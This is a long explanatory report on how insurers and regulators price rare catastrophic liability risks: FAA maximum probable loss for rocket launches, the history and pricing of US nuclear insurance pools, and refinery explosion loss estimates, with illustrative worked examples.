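4. Analysts add together the probabilities of all accidents with the same number of casualties, which gives a histogram.
5. Starting from the largest number, they add up the bars of the histogram to find the probability of at least that many casualties.
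6. They find the largest number of casualties that still has a probability of at least 1 in 10 million, multiply it by $3 million and add an amount for property.

Step 3 uses whole numbers because averages don't show how large an accident could be. An accident that injures 30 people once in 10 million launches adds the same average number of injuries per launch as one that injures three people once in 1 million launches, but it requires ten times as much cover.

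The table shows an invented launch, with both probabilities given as the expected number of times in 10 million launches.

| Casualties | Exactly this number | This number or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 100 |
| 5 | 9 | 20 |
| 10 | 8 | 11 |
| 20 | 2 | 3 |
| 30 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 60 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The largest number of casualties that meets the threshold is 30, which comes to $90 million, or $3 million each. The FAA has cut the factor it adds for property damage from 50% to 25%, according to GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018), so the maximum probable loss (MPL) is $112.5 million. An accident with 100 casualties would cost $375 million on the same assumptions, but it is too rare to meet the threshold.

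Estimating property losses as 25% of casualty losses can still be inaccurate. The estimate might be too high if debris fell on ordinary houses, which are cheap compared with the value the FAA puts on casualties. It would be far too low if debris destroyed an expensive but empty launch complex next door, because casualty losses would be small. The FAA can instead build a separate exceedance curve for property. This works for common types of houses and commercial buildings, but specialised structures need their own estimates.

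The simulations generally leave out blast waves that the atmosphere focuses on distant places, as well as toxic releases, because safety rules are supposed to control both. If those rules failed, an accident could cause harm that the maximum probable loss (MPL) does not include.

Launch companies cannot fully check the calculation either. The FAA's rulemaking committee asked for full access to a contractor's reports on the main simulation program, and the agency refused. The committee wants companies to be able to run the program themselves to see how a different site or flight path would change their requirement. In May 2026 the FAA told GAO that it now prefers this program to a quicker, less detailed one for all launches.

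The change of method seems to have lowered MPLs. The FAA's contractors concluded that the old casualty estimates had probably been too high, the opposite of what the modeller had told GAO in 2012. GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2017) found that the simulations and the smaller property factor both tended to reduce the required cover. The average third-party MPL was about $99 million on licences active in January 2012, with a range from $23 million to $267 million, and about $51 million on five licences the FAA issued in 2016. Those licences covered different launches, so the new method may account for only part of the fall. By 2024 the committee described MPLs as often around $100 million.

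### The $3 million casualty

The FAA has used a figure of $3 million per casualty since its first licence in 1988. At the time, juries often awarded about $1 million for a death in a transport accident, and the licensing office tripled that amount to be cautious. Two insurers and two modelling companies told GAO in 2012 that the figure was probably too low.

Inflation alone would have roughly doubled the $3 million figure. Congress set the ceiling on federal payments for launch accidents at $1.5 billion in 1988 and linked it to inflation. GAO estimated that the ceiling had reached $3.1 billion by 2017, and the same adjustment would raise $3 million to $6.2 million. A research institute that the FAA hired in 2015 also suggested a value about twice as high, but it could not get the database of past payouts it needed for a firm estimate.

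The US Department of Transportation uses a much larger figure, $9.6 million in 2016, to decide whether safety measures are worth their cost. The FAA considers this the wrong measure for an MPL. The figure reflects what people would pay to reduce their risk of death, while a liability insurer pays what courts award or claimants accept.

The rulemaking committee recommended keeping $3 million. It argued that the value has to cover injuries as well as deaths, and that MPLs would be cautious even with the looser threshold of 1 in 1 million that it also proposed. Its commercial reason was that a higher value would raise required cover almost in proportion, because the FAA had told it that casualties determine about 80% of third-party requirements for flight and nearly 100% of those for work before flight. However, the committee's own comparison figure, an average of $5.2 million for a death in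 a US light-aircraft, business-jet or helicopter accident, is well above $3 million.

Setting the value per casualty too low can also push the chance of a loss above the MPL past the threshold. If each casualty in the example cost $6 million, with property damage still adding 25%, the $112.5 million of cover would be enough for only 15 casualties. The chance of a larger loss would be 3 in 10 million, three times what the rule allows. A regulator that wants companies to carry less cover could change the threshold openly, so that the MPL still matches its stated definition.

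The FAA has come close to changing the value several times. In January 2021 officials told GAO that the agency and its industry advisers had settled on $5 million, but the agency postponed the change to work on other launch rules. By September 2025 the FAA had finished its own research and planned to propose new insurance rules in early 2026. GAO still listed its recommendation to update the value as open that month.

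### The proposal for a 1-in-1-million threshold

The committee also asked the FAA to raise the threshold to 1 in 1 million. In the example, 10 is the largest number of casualties that occurs at least ten times in 10 million launches, so the MPL would fall from $112.5 million to $37.5 million. The committee pointed out that in 1996 the FAA had estimated the risk of a third-party casualty at about 1 in 1 million. The FAA told the committee that this threshold would probably not produce negligible MPLs today, which removes the original reason for rejecting it.

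The committee's argument from the safety record is weaker. At the usual 95% confidence level, 1,000 launches without an injury are consistent with a chance of injury as high as 1 in 330 per launch. That is too few launches to tell whether a loss has a probability of 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million. Only the simulations can distinguish these probabilities, and their results depend on assumptions about how often rockets fail and how they behave after failing.

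The case for change is stronger for spectators. Customers, journalists and astronauts' relatives sometimes watch from inside a hazardous area after being briefed on the dangers. The rule treats them like people who know nothing about the launch, so a few dozen guests can raise the maximum probable loss (MPL). The committee proposed a 1-in-100,000 threshold for visitors who accept the risk, which the rule already uses for government staff who work on the launch.

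In a 2018 report, GAO criticised the FAA for adopting the new method without reconsidering the threshold. GAO's web page for the report still listed the recommendation as open in May 2026, and the rule still set the threshold at 1 in 10 million in mid-July 2026.

### What launch liability insurance costs

The MPL sets the policy limit, but the price depends on the whole exceedance curve and on the insurers' capital and expenses. The next table shows the effect of changing one feature of the example at a time. Expected claims are the average claims per launch, before any limit.

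| Change | Expected claims | MPL |
|---|---|---|
| None | $109 | $112.5m |
| Every accident is twice as likely | $218 | $112.5m |
| Every accident harms twice as many people | $218 | $225m |
| Each casualty costs $5m | $182 | $187.5m |
| The threshold rises to 1 in 1 million | $109 | $37.5m |

Doubling the chance of every accident doubles the expected claims but leaves the MPL unchanged, because accidents with 60 or more casualties are still slightly too rare to count. An insurer that priced from the MPL alone would miss the increase in risk. Raising the threshold cuts the cover the company needs to a third, even though the launch is as dangerous as before.

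Some brokers and one insurer told GAO in 2012 that launch companies paid premiums of about 1% of their coverage or less. At 1%, coverage for the average requirement of $99 million would have cost about $1 million per launch. Two brokers estimated that premiums for all space liability coverage worldwide totaled about $25 million a year. These figures are 14 years old and come from a few people in the market. The FAA does not track premiums, and its officials told GAO that companies are reluctant to reveal them.

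A rate on line of 1% would pay for one total loss in every 100 launches. For the invented launch, that is a premium of $1.125 million, about 10,000 times the expected claims. The example is not unusually safe, since the average in the table almost exactly matches a US licensing limit the committee cites from guidance issued in 2000, 0.00003 expected casualties per mission. Even at ten times that risk, expected injury claims would be only $900 per launch at $3 million per casualty.

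Actual losses have been larger than this, mainly because of property damage. GAO reported that by 2012 insurers had paid no claims for licensed US commercial launches but had paid some after military and NASA accidents. A US Air Force launch failure in 2006 caused about $30 million of property damage, and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 caused about $1.2 million. Spread over roughly 1,000 US launches, those two losses average about $31,000 per launch. The true average may be higher, since GAO gave them only as examples. Still, this estimate suggests that past losses explain only a few per cent of a $1 million premium.

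Capital could explain most of the rest. If insurers hold capital equal to a tenth of the limit and their owners require a 10% return, the return alone is 1% of the limit. Insurers have good reason to hold a lot of capital because the market is small. The $30 million of damage in 2006 was more than a year of worldwide premiums at the 2012 level, and a $500 million loss would use up 20 years of those premiums.

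The policy terms the FAA requires add to the insurer's risk. Insurers must pay from the first dollar, unless the launch company sets aside money for a deductible. They must pay even if the company has broken the policy's conditions, gone bankrupt or failed to pay its premium. The same policy protects the customer, the contractors and the US government, and for an orbital launch it lasts at least 30 days after ignition. An insurer cannot use the usual defences to avoid a bad claim, so it has to assess the launch properly beforehand.

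#### Flight record and trajectory

Insurers told GAO that the rocket's flight record and its path over water or land mattered more to the price of coverage than whether it carried people. By May 2012, the Atlas V had flown more than two dozen times without a failure, while SpaceX's Falcon 9 had flown successfully three times. Insurers expected to charge more to insure new rockets like the Falcon 9. They disagreed about how many successful launches make a rocket reliable, giving answers from 5 to 10.

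A record of five or ten successful flights is, on its own, weak evidence that a rocket is reliable. At 95% confidence, five successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate as high as 45%, ten with a rate as high as 26%, and 25 with a rate as high as 11%. Underwriters who accept a rocket after five or ten flights must therefore also be relying on engineering evidence, or on the fact that most failures harm nobody on the ground.

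The trajectory determines who is below when a rocket fails. A rocket that often fails over open ocean can still produce few claims, but even a reliable rocket can have a very large MPL if it passes over a city. Population growth near a launch site or under the flight path can therefore raise both the MPL and the premium, even if the rocket doesn't change.

#### Market capacity

In 2012 brokers and insurers estimated that at most about $500 million of cover was available for one launch, although one thought $1 billion might be possible. A small group of specialist insurers supplies this cover. The committee wrote in 2024 that requiring $300 million to $400 million across the industry would be unreasonable and probably unachievable.

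Higher layers usually cost less per dollar of cover, but this pattern can reverse as a requirement approaches the most that the market can supply. Each extra dollar of cover may then become disproportionately expensive, the committee explains, because the last insurers to join know that the broker has few alternatives. Small launch companies suffer most, because insurance makes up a larger share of the price of each of their missions.

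Events elsewhere can also affect prices. Aerospace insurers cover airlines too, so a bad year in aviation can leave them with less capital for rockets. Two insurers told GAO that after a large launch loss they would probably raise their loss estimates for all launches. Others thought cover might then fall below the amounts the FAA requires. One risk expert expected higher prices to attract new capital, as often happens after a disaster, but a company about to launch cannot wait for that. The rule allows the FAA to require less cover when the market no longer offers enough at a reasonable cost, though the committee complained that "reasonable cost" has not been defined.

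### Starship

SpaceX's Starship, the largest rocket ever flown, is an example of an estimate reaching the legal cap. Its required cover was reportedly $198 million for early test hops and $548 million for later flights. The larger figure presumably includes a separate amount, such as cover for government property, because the rule caps the third-party requirement at $500 million.

If each casualty is counted as $3 million and 25% is added for property damage, $198 million corresponds to about 53 casualties and $500 million to about 133. Required cover is capped at $500 million, so a rocket with an MPL of $510 million would need the same policy as one with an MPL of $2 billion. When the MPL exceeds the cap, the chance of a loss that uses up the whole policy could be well above 1 in 10 million, so an underwriter would have to ask for the exceedance curve.

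The damage so far has been small compared with these amounts. On Starship's first full flight, in April 2023, the engines shattered the concrete under the launch pad in Texas and scattered pieces over the surrounding land. In January 2025 the upper stage broke up on its way to space, and debris fell on the Turks and Caicos Islands, more than 2,000 kilometres away. The FAA knew of minor damage to one vehicle there. Another upper stage broke up on a similar path in March, and SpaceX lost a third upper stage during its return in May. The flights in August and October ended with planned splashdowns.

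The failures of early 2025 matter to an underwriter more as evidence of how often the rocket fails and where its debris goes than for the cost of the damage. Both affect the price even if the required cover stays at $500 million. A higher value per casualty would not increase that cover. At $6 million each, the same $500 million would pay for about 67 casualties instead of 133.

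## Rating a nuclear site with almost no claims history

When private companies began planning nuclear plants in the mid-1950s, US insurers had no claims record for them and no computer models of accidents. They set prices by judgement and promised to return most of the premiums if few claims came in. Seventy years later, American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers US plants, still has only one very large accident to learn from.

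### The pools of 1956

Congress opened nuclear energy to private industry in 1954, and companies soon asked liability insurers about limits of $50 million to $100 million. In *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, a 1959 paper for the Casualty Actuarial Society, Butler recalls that $5 million was then a large limit. He guesses that insurers worldwide could have supplied at most $20 million for one customer. In 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated the new industry, asked a group of insurance executives to study the problem. According to Paulding's *Basic Framework of Nuclear Insurance*, the group decided that insurers could cover nuclear hazards only by forming pools.

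Shareholder-owned insurers formed one liability pool in 1956, and mutual (policyholder-owned) insurers formed another. The first offered $46.5 million of cover per site and the second $13.5 million, for a combined limit of $60 million. They charged the same rates and reinsured each other, so each pool carried a fixed share of every site. McClure's *A Review of Nuclear Energy Insurance* reports that foreign reinsurers supplied about a third of the capacity of all the US nuclear pools by 1968.

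Members had to send every nuclear facility to their pool. Casualty insurers had earlier formed pools that members could use for whatever risks they did not want to keep, and those pools had lost money.

Engineers could give the pools little help in estimating the odds of an accident. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission published the Brookhaven Report, a study of major accidents. Some experts refused to put a number on the chance of a serious accident at a large reactor, while others put it between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1 billion per year. The report's estimates of the harm ranged from no injuries to 3,400 deaths and 43,000 injuries, with property damage from $500,000 to $7 billion.

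On a $60 million policy, those probabilities imply expected claims from major accidents of 6 cents to $600 a year. The highest price the pools had quoted by 1959 was $364,000, about 600 times the larger figure.

### The first prices

Butler describes the pools' method as "flying by the seat of your pants". The only US accident record came from government plants, where radiation from a major installation had never injured a member of the public. The pools looked at how insurers priced other valuable things that were rarely destroyed, such as ocean liners and the suspension bridges around New York, but learned nothing conclusive.

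Standby loans were a more useful comparison for the insurance pools. A bank charges for promising to lend money on request, even if the customer never borrows. The usual charge was 0.25% to 0.5% a year, or $150,000 to $300,000 on $60 million. An insurer takes more risk than the bank because nobody repays a claim, so the pools had a reason to charge a substantial premium however remote an accident seemed.

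To set prices for individual reactors, the pools invented a standard reactor and compared each real one with it on five factors:

- **Type.** Insurers believed that designs such as boiling-water and gas-cooled reactors differed in hazard.
- **Use.** A reactor that operators start and stop often is probably more dangerous than one that runs steadily.
- **Power level.** A larger reactor can do more damage.
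- **Location.** An accident in a desert would harm fewer people than one near a city.
- **Containment.** A strong outer shell should keep radioactive material inside after an accident.

Insurers used the comparison to price the first $1 million of cover, then used a fixed scale to price each further million. The table applies the 1968 scale to McClure's example, a power reactor whose first million of cover costs $50,000. By 1968, the pools could offer $74 million.

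| Layer | Price per $1m of cover | Rate on line | Premium for the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $1m | $50,000 | 5% | $50,000 |
| $1m to $5m | $25,000 | 2.5% | $100,000 |
| $5m to $10m | $10,000 | 1% | $50,000 |
| $10m to $20m | $5,000 | 0.5% | $50,000 |
| $20m to $40m | $2,500 | 0.25% | $50,000 |
| $40m to $60m | $1,250 | 0.125% | $25,000 |
| $60m to $74m | $1,000 | 0.1% | $14,000 |
| Whole policy | | 0.46% | $339,000 |

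Over most of this scale, the rate roughly halves each time the loss doubles. It is 1% in the middle of the $5 million to $10 million layer, 0.5% at $15 million and 0.25% at $30 million. A heavy-tailed loss curve has the same shape. The match may be a coincidence, since neither Butler nor McClure derives the scale from such a curve. But the pools did not price very large losses as if they were almost impossible.

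Prices varied considerably between facilities. The lowest quote for $60 million of coverage was $30,500, which matches the scale for a low-hazard plant making reactor fuel. Research and test reactors paid 50% more for the first $1 million of coverage because students and other members of the public were often nearby.

Liability insurers usually tie a premium to an exposure base, a measurable quantity such as payroll, sales or floor area that grows with the insured activity. The pools knew too little about nuclear hazards to choose one, so they charged each facility a flat amount per million of cover. They recalculated the amount every year and gave a discount for long shutdowns.

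The pools also set minimum prices. The lowest, for minor nuclear risks, was $18,750 for the full $74 million of cover. McClure gives this as 0.253% of the cover and compares it with a bank's standby charge. The correct figure is 0.0253%, so the pools were selling some cover for about a tenth of the lowest bank charge. The minimum for power reactors was higher, at 0.1%, but still below what a bank would charge.

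### Refunds after ten years

The pools put between 67% and 75% of each premium into a fund for claims and the cost of handling them. The rest covered commission, taxes, inspections, administration, profit and a reserve for catastrophes. Inspections took 5% of the premium, compared with 3.5% in ordinary liability insurance, because few people had the training to inspect a reactor.

Under the Industry Credit Rating Plan, the pools returned whatever claims had not used after ten years. McClure works through the refund they paid in 1968 on premiums from 1958:

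1. Customers had paid $357,465 in 1958, of which $243,480 went into the fund.
2. Contributions to the fund over the ten years from 1958 to 1967 came to $11,912,200, so 1958 accounted for about 2%.
3. After claims and an earlier refund, the fund held $11,801,093.
4. The customers of 1958 received their 2% share, which came to $241,209.

Policyholders got back 67% of their original premium, without interest for the ten-year wait. The refund was large because claims from 1957 to 1967 had cost only $112,378, less than 1% of what the insurance pools had set aside. There were two large claims. One followed a 1964 accident that killed a worker at a Rhode Island fuel plant, and the other was a disputed claim that an employee's exposure to radiation had caused a child's disability.

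The plan began as a way to avoid tax. If the pools had kept unused premiums as ordinary profit, tax would have taken much of the money they needed to pay for a catastrophe. The tax authorities accepted the plan because the money could never belong to the insurers. The plan also gave the pools an answer to critics who thought their prices were too high.

Butler reprints an example of how the plan would handle a bad year. Customers pay $57 million over 15 years, and claims take $30.7 million, including $20.5 million in a single year. The insurers keep a fixed 30%, or $17.1 million, and the remaining $9.2 million goes back to customers. If claims emptied the fund, the pools' members would have to pay the difference, because the plan did not allow them to charge customers more afterwards.

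The fund was far too small to pay a total loss. In 1968 it held nearly $14 million, less than a fifth of the $74 million limit. Premiums were about $3 million a year, and even without refunds the fund would have needed almost 30 more years to reach the limit. Some people in the industry wanted it to grow that large, but the biggest utilities objected to having their money tied up for so long.

Refunds gave a utility little reward for running a safe plant, because they depended on the whole industry's claims. A utility that paid 5% of the premiums would get back only about 5 cents of each dollar of claims it prevented. Any stronger incentive had to come from the price of its own policy.

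McClure wrote that after 11 years the pools still did not know whether their overall price level was right. Their claims record was excellent but short. At the end of 1966 they insured only seven fairly small power reactors. Even if all seven had run for ten years without a total loss, those 70 reactor-years would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a yearly chance of total loss as high as 4% per reactor. The pools had not raised their rates since 1957, although the cost of injury claims in general had risen by about 63% in a decade.

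### How American Nuclear Insurers rates a site

American Nuclear Insurers grew out of the 1956 pooling arrangement, one of its representatives explains in WTW's *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026). The insurer starts with a base premium for each site. According to Trout, its engineers inspect the site and give it an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge.

According to American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety*, inspectors collect information for underwriting and rating, and recommend ways to make losses less likely and less severe. Their work also covers how plants protect workers from radiation and control what they release into the environment. Failures in either area can lead to claims even if the reactor is undamaged.

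The surcharge gives the owner a reason to act on the recommendations, but probably a modest one. On a premium of $1.1 million, the 2025 average for a site with one reactor, a 20% surcharge would cost $220,000 a year. That might pay for better procedures or training but not for a major change to the plant. In the 1960s, the property pools, which insured the plants themselves, had a stronger tool. They could suspend cover immediately if an owner refused to shut down a machine that an inspector thought dangerous.

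*Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power* (Gudgel, 2023) examines how nuclear insurance developed and how it affected safety. Trout, citing Gudgel's research, reports that the Engineering Rating Factor correlates with Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports on the plants and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The Institute, which is the industry's own inspection body, usually keeps this index private.

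This suggests that surcharges fall on plants that other experts also consider less safe. It is weaker evidence that the insurers find anything the other inspectors miss. American Nuclear Insurers inspects independently but keeps in touch with both organisations to avoid duplicating work, so some of the agreement may come from shared information. A correlation also cannot show whether the surcharges are the right size, because an insurer could rank every plant correctly and still charge all of them double or half what their risk justified.

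The refund plan has long outlasted the original pools' uncertainty about a new technology. *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report to Congress (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), lists premiums and refunds under the plan through 2018. A plant's final cost may therefore be less than the premium it pays at the start of the year.

### What a $1.1 million premium implies

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the average premium for a single-reactor site in 2025 was about $1.1 million for $500 million of cover, a rate on line (premium divided by limit) of 0.22%. If insurers spent the whole premium on claims and every claim used the full limit, they would break even at one claim per site about every 450 years.

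Part of the premium may pay for expenses and a return on capital, so insurers could charge it without believing that a total loss will happen every 450 years. The next table shows how that figure changes once these are included. It assumes expenses of 20%, close to the pools' costs in 1959, and owners who want a 10% return on capital. The amounts of capital are illustrative.

| What the premium pays for besides claims | Left for claims | Years between total losses at break-even |
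|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.1m | About 450 |
| Expenses | $0.88m | About 570 |
| Expenses and the return on $5m of capital | $0.38m | About 1,300 |
| Expenses and the return on $8m of capital | $0.08m | About 6,300 |

The two amounts of capital are only 1% and 1.6% of the limit, but the difference between them changes the implied frequency nearly fivefold. Nobody can work out the insurers' estimate of that frequency from the premium without knowing how much capital they hold against each site.

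Part of the premium also covers smaller claims. On the 1968 scale, the first $10 million of cover accounted for 59% of the price of a full policy. The whole premium divided by the whole limit gave an average rate of 0.46%, enough to pay for one total loss every 218 years. The top layer, which only the largest losses would reach, cost 0.1%, or one total loss in 1,000 years. The average rate therefore made a total loss look almost five times as likely as the price of the top layer did.

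Refunds would lower the implied frequency further. If American Nuclear Insurers eventually returned two thirds of the premium, as the pools did in 1968, the net price would be about $370,000, or 0.07% of the limit. Before expenses, that would cover one total loss in about 1,400 years.

The premium sets a rough upper limit on the insurers' estimate of the risk. If they expect premiums to cover their claims, they must think that a site will cost them less than $1.1 million a year on average, and that the chance of a total loss in any year is below 1 in 450. The premium doesn't set a lower limit, because they might put that chance at 1 in 10,000 and charge the rest for capital and uncertainty. The plants must buy the cover and no rival pool offers it, so competition doesn't force the price down towards the expected claims.

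The fall in the rate from 0.46% in 1968 to 0.22% in 2025 is also not good evidence that insurers have become more confident, because the larger limit could account for all of it. Today's policies include many more of the cheap upper layers. If the pools had sold $500 million of coverage in 1968 and charged $1,000 for each million above $74 million, the premium for McClure's example reactor would have been $765,000, or 0.15% of the limit.

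Trout looks instead at how much risk the insurers keep. They have passed on a steadily smaller share of the risk to reinsurers, which he takes as a sign of growing confidence. But he also notes that the maximum cover they offer, adjusted for inflation, has not risen substantially since 1957. Insurers who were sure they were charging more than enough would have good reason to offer more cover.

### Three Mile Island

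The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island damaged a reactor core and led to the pools' only very large liability claim from a US power plant. The pools had $140 million of cover available. Insurers were ready to pay by the time the governor of Pennsylvania recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area. Adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return any unspent money, and families sent back several thousand dollars.

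The pools also paid lost wages to more than 600 people and families, and later settled a class action by nearby residents for economic losses. They eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs, which was 51% of the cover available in 1979. The payments that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes were for disruption and legal costs, not for radiation injuries. An accident can therefore use half the limit even if it makes few people ill, so an underwriter needs to know how many people live and work close enough to need evacuating.

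Earlier accidents had cost liability insurers far less. McClure describes two in which a reactor core briefly overheated, at Waltz Mills in Pennsylvania and Lagoona Beach in Michigan. They cost the property pools about $1 million and nearly $2 million. He adds that damage to a plant had rarely also led to a liability claim. The same kind of reactor failure can thus cost a liability insurer almost nothing or tens of millions of dollars.

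The $71 million that Three Mile Island cost liability insurers is small when averaged over the industry's history. US power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years before the accident. If about 95 reactors, close to today's number, ran throughout the 46 years that followed, the total is now about 4,900 reactor-years, and the accident cost insurers about $14,600 per reactor-year. Tripling that to allow for inflation gives only 4% of a single-reactor premium in 2025. Most of the premium must therefore be for losses that have not happened, or for expenses, capital and eventual refunds.

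### Premiums as accident forecasts

Trout argues that nuclear insurers judged the danger better than government experts did. He cites a 1981 technical report in which Chernick and colleagues inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident, with damage to the reactor core, about once in 400 reactor-years. The government's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*, led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, had estimated one in 20,000 reactor-years. Trout adds that a 1992 Nuclear Regulatory Commission study of actual events showed that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

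The two estimates differ by a factor of 50, but loadings alone could produce a gap of that size. If every serious accident used the full $140 million limit of 1979, expected claims would be $350,000 a year at 1 in 400 and $7,000 at 1 in 20,000. A 10% return on $3.4 million of capital, about 2.5% of the limit, would account for the difference. Insurers who accepted the government's figure could therefore have charged the same premium.

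A standby charge would also produce the figure of 1 in 400. The lowest bank rate that the pools considered in the 1950s was 0.25% a year, which would pay for one total loss in 400 years. The pools thought such a charge reasonable even if an accident was extremely unlikely.

Property insurance gives a similar result. The 1981 report was about a pool to pay for decommissioning nuclear plants, so its premium figures may have been for damage to plants rather than harm to outsiders. In 1968 the nuclear part of the property rate for McClure's typical power reactor was 28.9 cents per $100 of insured value. With no loadings, that would pay for the complete loss of a plant about once every 350 years. But McClure makes clear that the rate included a large margin. Claims and expenses had used only about 55% of the property pools' premiums, and he thought insurers would withdraw their support if the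 results were not excellent.

Chernick and colleagues may have allowed for loadings in calculating the 1 in 400 figure, but Trout does not explain their method. Unless they allowed for both loadings and partial losses, the figure is better evidence of what insurers charged than of what insurers believed about the risk.

Three Mile Island fits the higher frequency much better. Over 500 reactor-years, the chance of at least one serious accident is 71% if the yearly rate per reactor is 1 in 400, but 2.5% if it is 1 in 20,000. This supports Trout's view that the 1975 study was too optimistic about the plants of its time.

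Experience since then suggests a lower rate. At 1 in 400 per reactor-year, US power plants would have had about 11 further serious accidents in the roughly 4,400 reactor-years after 1979, but they have had none. Assuming constant risk, the full record of one accident in 4,900 reactor-years is consistent, at 95% confidence, with any rate between about 1 in 900 and 1 in 190,000. That range includes the government's estimate of 1 in 20,000 but not the 1 in 400 inferred from premiums.

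The risk probably changed, because operators and regulators made many improvements after Three Mile Island. A rate of 1 in 400 could have been roughly right for the reactors of the 1970s and far too high for the same reactors 20 years later. An underwriter who averages the whole record would overcharge the improved plants, but the record since the improvements contains no serious accident from which to estimate a new rate.

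## Rating refineries, chemical plants and offshore platforms

Refineries and chemical plants have had many more serious accidents than nuclear plants, so their underwriters have more losses to study. *Key Information Guidelines for Oil, Gas & Petrochemical Risk Engineering Survey Reports* (Jarvis and Goddard, 2024) cites an analysis of 150 major losses over 25 years. It explains how engineers should report the largest likely damage to a plant and the potential loss of income. It gives no method for estimating what the operator might owe the plant's neighbours, which liability underwriters have to price.

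### The site survey

An engineer visits the plant and writes the insurers a report on the age and capacity of each process unit, the spacing between units, recent shutdowns, maintenance and staffing. The analysis of 150 losses found recurring management failures, including poor inspection of pipes and vessels, badly controlled repair work and safety devices that were out of service. Jarvis and Goddard recommend rating each safeguard separately, because an overall score can hide one serious weakness behind several strengths.

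Insurers also want evidence that staff follow the written procedures, which they say survey reports often lack. At Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London that exploded in 2005, one tank had a gauge with alarms and a separate switch that should have shut off incoming petrol. According to the High Court's *Colour Quest Ltd & Ors v Total Downstream UK Plc & Ors* (2009), the gauge stuck and its alarms did not sound. The switch then failed because nobody had padlocked it in its operating position after a recent test. An engineer who had only noted that both safeguards existed would have rated the tank too favourably.

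### Estimating the largest explosion

The estimated maximum loss (EML) is an engineer's estimate of the largest loss from one credible accident at a site. Unlike the maximum probable loss for a rocket launch, it does not need a stated probability. At a refinery the accident is usually a vapour cloud explosion, in which escaped fuel evaporates, mixes with air and ignites. The reinsurer Gen Re notes that insurers often use this scenario to set policy limits.

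The engineer estimates the property damage in four steps:

1. List the vessels and pipes that hold large amounts of volatile material, with their contents, temperature and pressure.
2. Use a computer model to estimate how much would escape and how powerful the explosion would be. Crowded pipework makes the blast stronger.
3. Draw rings of decreasing blast pressure on a site plan, and estimate the share of the equipment's value that the blast would destroy in each ring.
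4. Add the cost of firefighting, debris removal and inflation during rebuilding.

Suppose a blast destroys 80% of the $600 million of equipment in the inner ring, 30% of the $500 million in the next and 5% of the $400 million in the outer one. The damage is $650 million. Adding 20% for the other costs brings the property EML to $780 million. The engineer estimates lost production separately, and Jarvis and Goddard say it can account for 60% to 70% of the money lost.

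The estimated damage depends a good deal on the choice of model. In standard blast calculations, the distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of its energy. An engineer who assumes twice the energy draws rings that are 26% wider and cover 59% more ground. Gustavsson, Shahriari and Lindgren (2010), in *Evaluating EML Modeling Tools for Insurance Purposes*, examined a Swedish refinery that two brokers had modelled with different software. They explain that insurers reach different results because there is no standard model. Jarvis and Goddard ask engineers to report their inputs so that each insurer can rerun the calculation.

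All the models may also miss the worst accident. According to *Buncefield Explosion Mechanism Phase 1*, published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, no hazard assessment of the Buncefield depot before 2005 would have anticipated such a severe explosion.

A toxic gas release adds little to a property EML because it may damage no equipment. For liability, the engineer instead estimates how much gas could escape, how far the wind would carry it at a harmful concentration and how many people live or work in that area.

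### From survey to premium

Suppose the owner of a refinery with $2 billion of annual sales wants liability cover for losses of up to $300 million and will pay the first $1 million of each loss itself. The rates and probabilities below are invented.

The underwriter starts with the first $10 million of each loss, where claims are common enough to be informative:

1. **Exposure base.** Similar refineries cost 60 cents in claims per $1,000 of sales, which gives $1.2 million a year.
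2. **Survey.** Overdue pipe inspections add 20%, and good emergency shut-off valves take off 10%. The estimate rises to $1.32 million.
3. **Claims experience.** The refinery's own claims have averaged $770,000 a year. The underwriter gives this record 40% weight and the estimate from the survey 60%, which gives $1.1 million.
4. **Retention.** The first $1 million of each loss accounts for half of that amount, so the insurer expects to pay $550,000.

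Sales are a convenient but imperfect exposure base. If the oil price doubled, the refinery's sales and premium would roughly double too, even though it would hold no more fuel. The quantity of fuel processed or stored would track the hazard more closely.

The refinery's claims record says almost nothing about losses above $10 million. For these the underwriter uses scenarios:

| Accident | Yearly chance | Claims by outsiders |
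|---|---|---|
| Fire with smoke and an evacuation | 1 in 50 | $20m |
| Explosion at night or on a weekend | 3 in 4,000 | $150m |
| Explosion during working hours | 1 in 4,000 | $500m |
| Toxic gas reaches a town | 1 in 4,000 | $400m |

The next table shows the price of each layer, including 1% of the limit as a return on capital and assuming that expenses take 20% of the premium.

| Layer | Expected claims | Premium | Rate on line |
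|---|---|---|---|
| $1m to $10m | $550,000 | $0.80m | 8.9% |
| $10m to $50m | $250,000 | $0.81m | 2.0% |
| $50m to $150m | $125,000 | $1.41m | 1.4% |
| $150m to $300m | $75,000 | $1.97m | 1.3% |
| Whole programme | $1,000,000 | $4.99m | 1.7% |

Expected claims account for a fifth of the whole premium but less than 4% of the premium for the top layer. The survey and the claims record therefore matter most in pricing the lower layers, while the price of the top layer depends mainly on what insurers charge for their capital. Even with all four layers, an explosion during working hours would leave the refinery owing $201 million.

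### Why a property estimate does not limit liability

The explosion in the example destroys $650 million of equipment at any hour, but claims by outsiders range from $150 million to $500 million. Much of the difference depends on how many people are nearby.

Buncefield exploded at about six on a Sunday morning. More than 600 businesses with about 16,500 employees occupied the industrial estate next door, yet the blast injured only 43 people, none seriously. The judge said it was easy to imagine the result if it had happened on a Monday morning. He added that cars filling the car parks would also have made the explosion stronger, because obstacles speed up the flame.

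Claims for lost business can extend well beyond the damaged buildings. The explosion destroyed the premises of 20 businesses, made those of another 60 unusable, and disrupted every business on the estate. The police and fire services may also evacuate people whose homes are undamaged, and spilled oil or chemicals can pollute land and water far from the site. In the United States, a jury may add punitive damages for serious misconduct. These depend on how the company behaved as well as the harm it caused, and some states do not let insurers pay them.

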